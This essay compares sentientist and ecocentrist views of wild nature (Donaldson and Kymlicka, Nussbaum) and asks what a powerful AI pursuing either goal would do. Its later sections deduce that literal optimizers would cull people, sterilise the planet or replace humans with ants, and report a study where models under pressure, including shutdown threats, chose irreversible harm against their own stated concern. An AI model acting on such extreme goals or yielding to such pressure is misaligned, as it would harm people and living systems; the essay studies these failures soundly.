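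In his response, *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, Cochrane (2026) remains sceptical that animal communities achieve peace and order, because violence is routine within them. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck is more sympathetic. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, he thinks it would be arrogant to make animals' territorial rights depend on human standards of non-violence, especially as people would use animals' failure to meet those standards as an excuse for more oppression.

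### Nussbaum's capabilities approach

Nussbaum also starts with individual animals, but she reaches almost the opposite view of people's role. The capabilities approach, which she and the economist Amartya Sen developed for human beings, judges a society by what its members are able to do and be. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she extended it to animals, for whom the capabilities that matter include living a normal lifespan, being healthy, moving about, playing and forming relationships.

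Justice requires bringing each animal up to a threshold, an adequate level of each important capability. It does not require the greatest possible total, and benefits to many animals can't make up for pushing one below the threshold. What counts as adequate depends on the species norm, the form of life characteristic of that kind of animal. For example, a gazelle needs open ground and a herd, while a mole needs neither. Nussbaum does not think everything a species typically does is valuable, so people have to evaluate the norm before relying on it.

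In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that an animal suffers injustice when someone wrongfully thwarts its efforts to live its life, whether through cruelty or neglect. She thinks people now have so much control over land, sea and air that nowhere is truly wild, and that they are responsible for the animals there. Donaldson and Kymlicka want people to withdraw from places that Nussbaum thinks people have a duty to look after.

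In her 2006 book, Nussbaum had already called for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". Sandler and Palmer quote this phrase as the long-term goal of reducing wild animal suffering. They also cite her 2023 book among works that point towards engineering predators not to hunt.

This goal is demanding even though an animal that reaches the threshold has no further claim, because most wild animals never come close to it. For every newborn to reach adulthood without the population growing, each female could have only two young. A gazelle that now has ten fawns would have to have 80% fewer, and a frog with 1,000 tadpoles 99.8% fewer. The frog would also need some way of keeping its two tadpoles alive. Nussbaum doesn't propose such reductions, but they follow if sentient young are entitled to a life of normal length.

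### The lion and the gazelle

Suppose a lion eats 100 gazelles a year for ten years. If hunting is part of a lion's flourishing, the lion can reach the threshold only if 1,000 gazelles fall below it. Nussbaum can't settle this conflict by counting animals, because each animal has its own entitlement. She also can't ignore the gazelles, since she writes that a painful death is just as bad for a gazelle when a tiger causes it as when a person does.

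Her solution is to describe the lion's capability differently. She argues that being able to kill small animals has no value in itself, but that being able to use predatory instincts, and so avoid the pain of frustration, may be valuable. Her example is a zoo that gave a tiger a large ball on a rope, with about the resistance and weight of a gazelle, which seemed to satisfy the tiger. If a predator can flourish with a substitute, its flourishing is compatible with the gazelle's.

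This may work for a tiger in a zoo, whose keepers bring meat every day. A pride of lions would need a supply of meat that didn't come from other animals, and something to replace what lionesses do together when they hunt and what cubs learn by watching. Perhaps people could provide all this one day, but the lions would then be living a life that people had designed. If people may remove killing from the species norm because it harms others, the norm protects lions from frustration but doesn't protect their way of life.

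Nussbaum can admit that the conflict is tragic for now, meaning that some animal goes without something it is entitled to whatever people do. In *Justice for Animals* she takes from Hegel the idea that people should respond to such conflicts by working towards a world where they no longer arise. Until then she wants people to leave most predation alone, because they know too little and could easily cause a disaster. She also wants them to stop selling tourists the chance to watch a kill.

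The philosopher Simon Hailwood replied to Nussbaum in 2012 that some misfortunes are part of the conditions under which a theory of justice has to operate. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree. Most people accept that human beings die and don't think societies should spend everything they have on abolishing death. Donaldson and Kymlicka say people should likewise accept predation as part of wild animals' lives "for the foreseeable future". This is a reasonable view of what justice demands today, but a weaker guide to what it would demand of someone who could foresee much more.

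### Four cases

Consider four things that people might do for the gazelles on a savannah. The table gives the most natural verdict under each theory.

| | Sovereignty | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in water during a freak drought | Allowed, if the herd can manage alone afterwards | Required, if it does more good than harm |
| Vaccinate the herd against a new virus | Required, if it works and doesn't lead to permanent management | Required, and for old diseases too |
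| Give contraceptives every year so that fewer gazelles starve | Ruled out | Allowed, and better than shooting or starvation |
| Remove the lions | Ruled out | Ruled out for now, but allowed once lions can live well without hunting |

Under the sovereignty theory, whether people should truck water to gazelles during a drought depends on how often the rains fail. If they fail every few years, the herd's way of life has adapted to it, and bringing water each time would make the gazelles dependent on people. This limit would hold even if the water were free. The verdict changes if human-caused climate change made the drought worse, because people then owe compensation for the harm. For Nussbaum, the only question is whether the water helps. It may not if more gazelles survive to go hungry next year, but someone who could predict that could plan for it.

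Foxes can be vaccinated without being trapped, using baits dropped from planes, although Donaldson and Kymlicka say that people could include wild animals in a public health scheme only by trapping, caging and training them. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that he favours one-off interventions and opposes permanent management in which people take over feeding and sheltering. Yearly baiting falls between the two. Like permanent management, it might have to continue for decades if the disease is long established, but it hardly restricts the animals. If the sovereignty principle protects the animals' freedom, it should allow yearly baiting.

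The same reasoning counts against the ban on contraceptives, which people might also deliver in bait. Donaldson and Kymlicka can answer that deciding how many young an animal has interferes with its life much more than curing it of a virus does. That seems right for gazelles, which raise their young. It is much less convincing for frogs, where Kymlicka's case rests mainly on the animals that eat tadpoles. Suppose predators eat 300 of every 1,000 tadpoles and most of the others starve. Someone who understood the pond well enough might halve the number of eggs and leave the predators as well fed as before, in which case Kymlicka would have little reason to object.

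Nussbaum preferred non-violent population control, such as sterilisation, to killing. Raising young is presumably one of a gazelle's capabilities, so sterilising a female for life would push her below the threshold, but a contraceptive that let her have two or three fawns instead of ten would not. The threshold therefore limits intervention in principle but still allows a very large contraception programme.

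Both theories rule out killing lions to protect gazelles, because a lion has the same kind of claim as a gazelle. They differ about moving the lions to a sanctuary and feeding them meat grown from cells. Nussbaum's main objections are that the lions might be miserable and that the gazelles might multiply and starve. McMahan could accept both as reasons to wait, and both would disappear if people learned how to prevent these problems. Donaldson and Kymlicka object to the confinement itself.

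### Would better knowledge remove the limits?

An argument against intervention that relies on ignorance should weaken as people learn more. Donaldson and Kymlicka made this point themselves in *Zoopolis*, in a passage that Horta quotes. They wrote that if the only objection were that people make mistakes, people could already begin small pilot projects to learn how to re-engineer nature. Katz adds that waiting does harm, because the suffering is severe enough to make the problem urgent.

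Nussbaum's limits would therefore do little to restrain someone with great knowledge and power. She would not be allowed to sacrifice some animals to benefit others, and she would have no duty to improve lives that were already good enough. But she would have a duty to replace the natural with the just as soon as she safely could, and very little wild nature would remain.

The principle behind *Zoopolis* is stronger. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that permanent management would be impractical and would also violate wild animals' right to live autonomously. He holds that no amount of skill would make it acceptable to put a lion under permanent care when it could live its own life. He grants that after many generations the descendants of today's wild animals might be happy in a well-managed zoo, but he argues that people may not sacrifice the animals alive now for the sake of those descendants.

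That answer is incomplete because it assumes that the change would have to be coercive. Suppose someone released a gene drive that made each generation of lions a little less inclined to hunt, without harming the lions already alive. No existing lion would lose its freedom, and its descendants would never want the life they had missed. Donaldson and Kymlicka could object that this would destroy the lions' way of life, but they value ways of life for the sake of the individuals who live them, and here no individual would be worse off. An ecocentrist could still object that something valuable had disappeared.

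The gazelles and lions also have no way to enforce their rights. Bauböck points out that states are equals partly because they make international law together, whereas any treaty about wild animals would be a treaty among human states. The animals' sovereignty would last only as long as those states chose to respect it.

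## What a powerful AI would do with either goal

Many arguments for leaving nature alone depend on what people can't yet do. If an AI could count every animal on a continent, predict how the loss of one species would affect the others, and get a vaccine, a contraceptive or an edited gene to each animal, its actions would depend almost entirely on its goal.

"Preserve nature" and "help wild animals" are too vague for an optimizer, which needs a measure that ranks outcomes. The table covers three measures that an ecocentrist might choose and three that a sentientist might. Its entries are deductions rather than forecasts, because they assume that the AI pursues one measure as far as it can and gives no weight to anything else.

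| Measure | Culling | Disease | Predators | Lifeless planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most species | Kills any number of common animals to save a rare species | Keeps every parasite alive somewhere | Keeps a few of each species | Seeds them with life |
| Closest match to a past date | Kills animals that exceed their past numbers | Brings back the diseases of that date | Restores them | Leaves them lifeless |
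| Least disturbance of natural processes | Stops all culls | Lets it spread | Leaves them alone | Depends on the wording |
| Least suffering | Kills painlessly until no animals are left | Ends it along with its hosts | Removes them and their prey | Keeps them lifeless |
| Most happiness minus suffering | Replaces animals with happier ones | Ends it | Removes or redesigns them | Fills them with happy beings |
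| Respect for rights, as Regan understood them | Stops all culls | Mostly lets it spread | Leaves them alone | No clear answer |

A capable AI would know that nobody who asked for more species wanted that goal taken to an extreme. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on whether its training had given it the goal of increasing the number of species or of doing what those people wanted.

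### Three ways to preserve nature

An AI that maximises the number of species has no reason to keep many animals of any one kind. A few hundred wolves in an enclosure count as much as tens of thousands across Siberia. If frozen embryos are enough for a species to count as surviving, the AI needs no living wolves. It would cull common animals wherever they threatened a rare one, because killing rats doesn't reduce the number of species as long as some rats survive. It would also keep the screwworm, but only needs one captive colony to do so.

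New species count too, so the AI would try to create them. Isolated populations slowly evolve into separate species, and small animals need less room. A female Siberian tiger ranges over roughly 400 square kilometres, so 100 females need about 40,000. If the AI divided that land into walled plots of one square kilometre, and a different beetle species eventually evolved in each, it would lose the tiger and gain 40,000 beetle species. Most ecocentrists would find this grotesque, and a sentientist who thinks beetles suffer might consider it even worse than the original forest.

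Using a historical baseline rules out the walls, but what the AI does then depends heavily on the date chosen. An AI restoring the Serengeti of 1870 would keep out the rinderpest virus, which had not yet arrived, while one restoring the Serengeti of 1900 would bring it back. In Texas, an AI restoring almost any date before the 1960s would bring back screwworm. The human population is the largest departure from most baselines. About half a billion people were alive in 1500, so an AI restoring that year would have to remove some 94% of today's population unless its designers exempted humans.

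The outcome also depends on what the baseline records. If it records only population sizes, such as 1,000 deer and 20 wolves, the AI could maintain them by feeding the wolves cultured meat and giving the deer contraceptives, so that no deer would have to starve or be eaten. If it also records causes of death, the AI has to make sure that wolves kill the right number of deer every year. A sentientist could accept the first baseline, but an ecocentrist who values predation would object that it allows the AI to turn the ecosystem into a zoo.

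Someone who values undisturbed processes wants the AI to do as little as possible. It wouldn't vaccinate foxes, shoot deer or reintroduce wolves. Its main job would be to keep people out, and a powerful AI could keep out everyone, even a hiker who wants to help a tortoise stuck on its back. Hunger, disease and predation would continue for as long as the AI kept people out, which might be far longer than any government has lasted.

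This goal is also unclear about damage that people have already done. On Gough Island, for example, the AI might leave the mice because poisoning them is interference, or remove them because sailors brought them. A place that stays wild only because the AI guards its border may also lack the freedom from control that some people value most in wild places.

### Three ways to help animals

An AI that minimises suffering would probably begin with work that any advocate would welcome, such as curing mange. But the only way to eliminate suffering entirely is to have no sentient beings, including people. R. N. Smart drew this conclusion from negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly, and a powerful AI might actually have such a weapon.

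Even if no animals were left, they might evolve again. Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, longer than animals have existed so far. The AI would therefore have a reason to kill the plants and bacteria too. This is the worst outcome in the table for an ecocentrist, and very few people who say they want less suffering would accept it.

An AI that maximises happiness minus suffering has no special reason to keep wild animals either. Suppose an animal of kind *i* has welfare *w*ᵢ and uses an amount *r*ᵢ of land, food and energy. With a fixed supply of resources, the AI gets the most welfare by spending all of it on whichever kind has the highest ratio

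*w*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ

plus whatever that kind needs to live on. A mixture does worse unless several kinds tie. A savannah is a mixture of thousands of kinds, so by this measure it is nearly always a poor use of the land. If computers could run happy minds on less energy than an animal needs, there might be no animals at all.

A right limits what an agent may do rather than giving it something to maximise. An AI that respected animals' rights as Regan understood them would not harm the deer on Catalina, even if rare plants died out. It would also leave wolves elsewhere alone. It would behave almost the same way as the AI that protects natural processes, but for entirely different reasons.

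An AI told to minimise the number of rights violations by anyone would have a reason to kill all eight billion people. People slaughter more than three billion mammals a year, so killing them all would reduce the total number of violations within three years. Regan's main point was that nobody may make such a trade. An AI that followed Nussbaum instead of Regan would end predation as soon as it safely could.

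### Seeding other planets

The chemist Michael Mautner has argued since the 1970s that living things have a purpose in spreading life, and that people should therefore send microbes to other solar systems. An AI trying to maximize the number of species should do this, since one successful planet might eventually produce millions. An AI trying to maximize natural processes should do it too. But an AI trying to disturb nature as little as possible should leave lifeless planets alone, because they are also part of nature.

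The philosopher Gary O'Brien argued in 2022 that sentient animals might evolve on a seeded planet, and that their suffering is a strong reason against such missions. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes, so most seeded planets might never have any. But if an AI seeded 1,000 planets and animals evolved on only 1% of them, ten planets would have wild animals, whereas the AI could end the suffering of wild animals on only one planet by staying on Earth.

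Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who works on strategy at Wild Animal Initiative, writes in a March 2026 post that animal suffering on Earth can't fall below zero, while the number of planets someone could seed with life is very high. For someone who wants the least suffering, preventing that seeding may matter more than anything an AI does on Earth. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and can't tell which is greater in nature, has no reason to want more or fewer animals.

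Eckerström Liedholm cites a 2025 paper by Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg to argue against locking in a decision too early. This is good advice for nearly everyone in the dispute, because people could still seed a lifeless planet a century from now, but they could not remove the microbes after seeding it.

People on each side would also disagree among themselves about whether to seed other planets with life. Someone who wants to restore the past and someone who wants to minimise suffering would both leave Mars alone. Someone who wants as many species as possible and a utilitarian would both fill it, though with very different creatures.

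### If AI goes well for people

Writers on AI and animals mostly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?*, a 2025 essay, contrasts two instructions an AGI might be given. An AGI told to care about individual wild animals could help end an enormous amount of suffering from disease, starvation and predation. One told only to preserve nature as it is would pass up even targeted campaigns against painful diseases. According to the essay, the second instruction is likely to be common among the people who control such systems.

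In March, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In his post, Eckerström Liedholm put the chance of this at about 30%, mainly because he thinks an AGI that goes well for people will probably have roughly the values of an average person today. Those values permit factory farms and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. If they became locked in, concern for animals could no longer spread. He thinks cheap cultured meat might end animal farming anyway, but he sees nothing similar that would help wild animals.

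The estimate depends heavily on his definition of going well. For animals, the ratio of good to bad experiences has to be meaningfully higher than today, and above one. An AGI that left nature as it is would not count as going well for wild animals, even if their lives were already good. People only have to end up no worse off than they are now. With the same standard for both, the probability would be higher, though probably not for someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives. Eckerström Liedholm thinks suffering is somewhat more likely than not to outweigh happiness in the wild, but he is very uncertain.

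There is also an argument for optimism, which is that an AI serving human wishes would devote most resources to human flourishing and few to jungles. An advanced civilisation would have many uses for its land and energy, and people have usually given up wild nature when they wanted something else. And because nobody designs nature to maximise suffering, the good on planets designed for happiness should far outweigh the bad on an equal number of wild planets.

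This argument is reasonable about the share of planets left wild, but not about their number. If people settled a million planets and left 0.1% of them wild, there would be 1,000 planets of predators and parasites. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could accept that in exchange for everything else settlement brings. Someone who wants the least suffering would see a thousandfold increase over the wild animal suffering on Earth.

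The optimistic argument also assumes that wild nature needs continuing investment. But microbes copy themselves, so a small group with a few rockets could seed a planet that nobody else was willing to pay for. People may also treat nature differently once they are rich. Most of the land they cleared went to growing food, and Europe's forests have expanded since 1990. An ecocentrist would still find the argument bleak, because it predicts that future people won't care enough about wild nature to keep much of it.

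### Extrapolating what animals want

Designers might avoid choosing between the six measures by telling an AI to work out what people would want on reflection. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the goal of doing what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to consider it.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret thinks that extrapolating only human wishes leaves out most of those affected. Few people would accept an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, even if men might turn out to be fair to women on reflection, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. He argues that excluding sentient non-humans has the same fault. One result could be wild animal suffering on other planets, if people terraform them for their beauty or carry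 microbes there on badly cleaned spaceships.

His alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, covers all present and future sentient beings. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and improve the model's knowledge and reasoning without changing the real animal. It would then act on whatever the improved models agreed on. It would include new beings as they came into existence. If it instead counted the beings expected to exist after its action, it could skew the result by creating vast numbers of easily pleased minds.

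Yudkowsky has warned that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very different from ours, and some critics fear an AI with a predator's goals. Moret replies that the wishes of prey would count too, and that no desire is stronger than the desire to escape intense suffering. If he is right, the AI he proposes would very probably end predation, since prey greatly outnumber predators.

Ecosystems have no wishes to extrapolate, so an ecocentrist's values would count only as the wishes of the people who hold them. Those people would be a minority among the eight billion humans in Yudkowsky's proposal, and Moret's, which includes any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, might add 10¹⁹ mites and springtails. On reflection, these animals might also value the forest for its own sake. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what even a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would be, which makes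 it hard to share his confidence about the result.

He also doubts whether anyone should try to build it. An AI that cared about digital minds might create a great many of them and misjudge how much they suffered, and an error that reversed its goal would be horrific. Pushing for his proposal could also provoke a backlash from people who want human wishes to come first. He claims only that there are very strong reasons for it, which other reasons may outweigh.

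### The tyranny of the tiny

*Moral Value for Sentient Animals? Alas, Not Yet* (Dearnaley, 2023) gives another reason for caution. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, so if an AI gave each ant the same moral weight as a person, ants together would count about 2.5 million times as much as humanity.

Ants would outvote people, and the resources that support one person could also support millions of ants. An AI maximising total welfare would therefore gradually replace people with ants, though Dearnaley suggests it might keep about a hundred people to prevent extinction. It would then replace the ants with something smaller.

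No serious defender of animals thinks an ant should count as much as a person, since an ant presumably has fewer and weaker interests. But lower weights don't easily solve the problem. Dearnaley tries a weight that rises with the logarithm of the number of connections in the brain. This gives a person about 14 units and an ant about 8, so ants as a group still outweigh people by more than a million to one.

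An AI that maximizes total weighted happiness would favor the species with the highest ratio of moral weight to resources needed, *w*/*r*. An ant needs about a ten-millionth of a person's resources, so if the AI can make both equally happy for their kind, it will prefer ants whenever one ant counts for more than a ten-millionth of a person. Rethink Priorities' middle estimate for a silkworm, 0.002, is 20,000 times that. Dearnaley concludes that weights have to rise in proportion to the resources an animal needs, though he admits that this is a fudge with no moral justification. Every species then has the same ratio, and the AI has no reason to replace one with another. But if designers set one beetle's weight even 1% too high, an optimizer would replace all the other species with that beetle.

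Suppose they got the weights right. Dearnaley describes what caring for every animal would then involve:

- Predators would need meat without nerves, which for some snakes would have to wriggle.
- Small robots would follow carnivores that hunt even when they aren't hungry, including water fleas about a millimetre long.
- Internal parasites would need living tissue to burrow through, grown without working neurons, unless the AI let them die out.
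- Every species would need birth control, so the stability of every ecosystem would depend on the AI's ethics.

Simply removing the predators would be especially drastic at sea, where nearly every animal large enough to see eats other animals.

Dearnaley thinks a superintelligent AI with very advanced technology might manage all this, but that nobody should attempt it sooner. Until then, he would let animals count only as much as people care about them, which he expects to favour the large, fluffy ones. This protects people, but it leaves animals that nobody cares about without protection, which is what Moret objected to.

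His argument is strongest against an AI that maximises total welfare with no limits on how it does so. An AI that was not allowed to kill or sterilise people to raise the total would not replace them with ants, however much it valued each ant's welfare. It might still give ants nearly everything that nobody had a right to. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong extend the worry to AI systems, whose welfare might also outweigh people's if they became sentient and numerous enough.

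### Which values to fix

Advocates for animals therefore have to decide how much to specify. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, published in 2026, recommends fixing general principles and leaving difficult practical questions to a wiser AI. Its author gives these levels of confidence, among others:

| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Treat sentient beings with compassion | 99.9% |
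| Treat animals as sentient, using the best evidence on how much they can feel | 98% |
| Work to reduce suffering and increase happiness | 85% |
| Work to abolish the slaughter of animals for food, clothing and research | 70% |

The case for fixing only a few beliefs is stronger than it looks from the probability of each belief alone, because if the four were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be only 58%. The author finds some questions too hard to settle now, including how far to intervene in nature. Using gene drives to abolish wild animal suffering is one specific outcome that people probably shouldn't fix in advance.

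However, fixing an AI's principles may still decide between sentientism and ecocentrism. An AI required to reduce suffering and increase happiness, with no instruction about species or ecosystems, would be biased toward sentientism. It would leave wolves alone only if doing so made animals happier. An AI with a fixed duty to protect species would be equally biased toward ecocentrism.

Designers can't yet set an AI's values this precisely. Anima International describes current training as closer to switching a principle on or off than to giving it a weight. One option is to train models on cases most people agree about, such as buying eggs from better farms, and hope the models learn a sound general rule. The author says nobody knows whether an AI trained this way would reach an acceptable answer about ending predation.

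In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how long the effects of such training last. They trained one small model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. The first scored 77% on a test of animal ethics and the second 40%. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the difference had practically disappeared. Companies train much larger models on far more data, so this is weak evidence about their models, but it suggests that giving an AI a value doesn't ensure that the value will survive later training.

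### What AI companies have written

Most attempts to align AI with human values focus almost entirely on people, according to Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026). Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, now includes the welfare of animals and other sentient beings among the things Claude should consider. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world. These two concerns would conflict on Gough Island. Anthropic writes that it cares less about Claude's ethical theories than about Claude's skill in particular situations, so it would presumably leave that conflict to Claude's judgment.

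OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these principles mentions animals or ecosystems, although harm minimisation and care could cover both. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and a model that followed this principle on Catalina would presumably help the Conservancy plan its cull or an animal charity plan a contraception programme, whichever was using it.

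*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, proposes that AI should support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm. Ecological flourishing doesn't guarantee that individual animals fare well, because an ecosystem can flourish while most of the fawns in it starve.

### Testing models on nature and on animals

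In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from environmental surveys to 31 of today's AI models and found that many gave more environmentally progressive answers than the average German respondent.

Models often fail to act on such opinions under pressure. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave models decisions in which one option did irreversible harm, often to living systems, for a short-term gain. They then added pressure, such as a quota or a threat to shut the model down. One open model never chose the harmful option at the lowest pressure but chose it in 77% of cases at the highest. Northen and Wang also tested 21 widely available models, and only seven mostly resisted the pressure. Eleven gave a usable rating of their own concern, and six of those acted against it.

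The test also includes cases, such as controlling crop pests, where the correct answer is to go ahead. That is sensible for a farm, but it means the designers have already decided how much a caterpillar's life counts.

Animal welfare has its own tests. ANIMA, the one Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, began with 26 questions and now has 115. A second AI model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it offers a less harmful alternative. The questions cover wildlife management, and *Assert, don't describe* (2026) lists wild animals as a separate category, but none of the 13 criteria concerns species or ecosystems. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, which is closer to the choices a land manager faces.

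None of these tests seems designed to set an ecosystem against the animals in it. Suppose a model has to advise the managers of Gough Island on whether to poison the mice. It could lose marks on ANIMA for the mice's suffering if it recommends poison, and on Northen and Wang's test for letting the albatrosses disappear if it advises against it. We could therefore learn little from high scores on both tests about what the model would do with an island, and even less about what it would do with a continent.

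A powerful AI might do what its instructions implied. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book holiday activities for customers who didn't mention animals. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time and the worst about 19%, partly because the harmful activity was always the closest match to the request. When the models were told that they worked for a company that cared about people, animals and places, the rate rose by 48 percentage points on average. If models manage land in the same way, the person who writes their instructions will largely decide whether they try to preserve ecosystems or relieve wild animal suffering.

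## Compromises between the two goals

The people who write an AI's instructions could ask for some ecosystem preservation and some relief of wild animal suffering. Many such compromises last because neither side has much power. An optimizer, however, will look for the outcome that scores highest under its instructions, so a compromise survives only if that outcome still gives both sides a good part of what they want.

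### Policies both sides accept

Both sides can oppose irrigating a natural desert. An ecocentrist wants to keep the desert, and a sentientist who thinks most small animals have bad lives doesn't want the added water and plants to support many more of them. Both can also support protecting elephants, which eat vegetation that would otherwise feed smaller animals with many young. Katz mentions David Pearce's proposal to give elephants contraceptives, veterinary care, water during droughts and even psychiatric care. He thinks this wouldn't have to do much ecological harm, since people already control or live alongside most herds.

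Some of these agreements are coincidental. A sentientist who opposes irrigating a desert to limit the number of animals that suffer may want to turn grassland into desert for the same reason. Whales, like elephants, eat a great deal, but their droppings fertilise plankton, so protecting whales may increase the number of small animals.

A powerful agent would also quickly run out of policies that both sides support. After that, any further gain for one side would make things worse for the other. An AI that may act only when both sides agree would then stop, leaving most predation, hunger and disease in place, which an ecocentrist could accept much more easily than a sentientist could.

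### One goal as a limit on the other

In 2020, Denmark announced 15 national nature parks where horses and cattle would graze behind fences, in place of the wild herds that once lived there. The aim is ecological, but these animals come from domesticated stock, so Denmark's animal welfare law requires managers to monitor them and to step in when their welfare falls below a critical level. Katz considers the parks a real but limited compromise. Managers who follow the law should never allow deaths like those at the Oostvaardersplassen, where more than 3,000 animals died in one winter.

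A ranger who likes horses will keep them much better fed than the law requires. An AI whose goal was to preserve as much natural hunger as the law allows would keep every horse just above the legal minimum and do nothing for the voles and frogs, which nobody is required to monitor.

The limit can also run the other way, so that an AI reduces suffering but has to preserve species. A simple model shows how much depends on where people set the limit. Let *x* be the share of land that they leave wild. They manage the rest for the welfare of animals, so the sentientist's gain is 1 − *x*. Ecologists have found that the number of species in an area rises much more slowly than the area itself, often roughly as its fourth root. The share of species that survive is then

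*x*^0.25

An AI that maximised the sentientist's gain while keeping 90% of species would leave 66% of the land wild. If it had to keep only half of the species, it would leave 6% wild.

A limit has a great advantage with an optimizer because the agent can't trade it away, however large the gain elsewhere. Its weakness is that the other side gets everything beyond the limit. The wording also has to be right, since an AI could satisfy a rule against extinctions by keeping species in a few small enclosures.

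### Adding up the two values

Another option is to give each goal a weight and add them. If *w* is the weight on the ecocentrist's value *E*(*x*), the AI maximises

*w* *E*(*x*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

Suppose the ecocentrist cares equally about every hectare, so that *E*(*x*) = *x*. Because the AI is optimizing, it leaves all the land wild if wild land has a weight of 0.51 and none if the weight is 0.49, even if whoever set the weights wanted a balance between the two goals. If the weights are exactly equal, every division is equally good.

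The result is very different if the ecocentrist cares about the number of species. The first few wild areas then save many species and later ones save fewer, so the best share of land to leave wild is

*x* = (*w*/(4(1 − *w*)))^(4/3)

or all of it, if the formula gives more than 1. Equal weights leave about 16% of the land wild, which keeps 63% of species. A weight of 0.6 leaves 27%, and a weight of 0.8 or more leaves everything wild.

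A weighted sum therefore produces a real compromise only when at least one side gains less and less from each extra hectare. This is true of people who want to save species. It probably isn't true of people who value predation and natural selection in themselves, because doubling the wild land roughly doubles both. It isn't true of most sentientists either, because each additional deer that starves suffers as much as the others.

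### Dividing the land

The biologist E. O. Wilson argued that people should reserve half of the Earth for nature. In the model, this would keep 84% of species and leave the other half to the sentientist, although Wilson was not proposing a compromise with sentientists. Current Affairs' *Who Is Nature For?* (2021) objects that the idea of a nature separate from people denies history. This is a serious problem for any plan to divide the Earth between the two goals, because people live in both parts.

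Dividing the land suits optimizers better than a weighted sum does, because each can pursue its goal without limit on its own land. But this works only if animals and interventions stay on their side of the border. Katz admits that the fenced areas where he would test bold interventions can't contain animals that fly, migrate or live in the sea. A self-sustaining gene drive could also spread across the border.

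The two sides also have to agree on how much land each gets. A standard method, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, starts with what each side would have if they failed to agree. It then picks the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible. If *E*₀ and *S*₀ are what the ecocentrist and the sentientist would have without a deal, the bargain maximises

(*E*(*x*) − *E*₀)(1 − *x* − *S*₀)

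The table gives the result for an ecocentrist who cares about species.

| Without a deal | Land left wild | Species kept | Sentientist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing | 20% | 67% | 80% |
| A coin toss gives one side all the land | 24% | 70% | 76% |
| Half the land stays wild and people farm the rest | 73% | 93% | 27% |
| All the land stays wild | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, no bargain is possible. The ecocentrist already has everything she wants, so any change makes her worse off, and the sentientist has nothing to offer in return. An ecocentrist who expects to win anyway therefore has no reason to negotiate.

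The third row is closer to the real world, where people use a lot of land to produce food. If cheap cultured meat freed that land, both sides could gain by sharing it. This row is based on the assumptions that the sentientist sees no benefit in the farmland as it is and that nobody else wants the land.

Larger trades may be possible in space. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which one group turns the Milky Way into an ordinary utopia while utilitarians take every other galaxy, so each gets nearly everything it wants. An ecocentrist and a sentientist could make a similar trade if the ecocentrist mainly cares about the species that exist now. Earth would stay wild, and nobody would seed other planets with life. If people would otherwise have seeded 999 planets, each with as much suffering as Earth, the trade would prevent 99.9%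 of the total suffering.

That trade would not satisfy an ecocentrist who wants as many living worlds as possible. Forethought argues more generally that people with different views gain little from trade when both sides always want more resources and each places little value on the other's preferred use of them. The outcome also depends on how much power each side starts with.

Forethought worries most about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless a sentientist hands over resources. In this dispute, a group that wanted more land could threaten to seed a planet with predators and parasites. The sentientist would lose whether she gave in or refused, so a deal between the two sides would need to prevent threats as well as enforce promises. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make reliable contracts much easier, but isn't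 sure everyone would accept a system that reliably stops threats.

### If nobody knows which view is right

A person who is unsure whether ecosystems matter for their own sake, a state philosophers call moral uncertainty, faces a version of the same problem. She could follow the view she finds most likely, but then she would ignore the other view even if she gave it a 49% chance of being right, however much was at stake.

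The most popular alternative is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. The decision-maker scores each option under each view, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is correct, and adds the results. This is the weighted sum again, except that each view's weight depends on how likely it is and how much is at stake if it is true.

High stakes can outweigh everything else. Suppose she finds the two views equally likely but thinks a million times as much is at stake if sentientism is true, because there are so many mites and springtails. The best choice in the model is then to leave about 24 hectares of the Earth's land wild.

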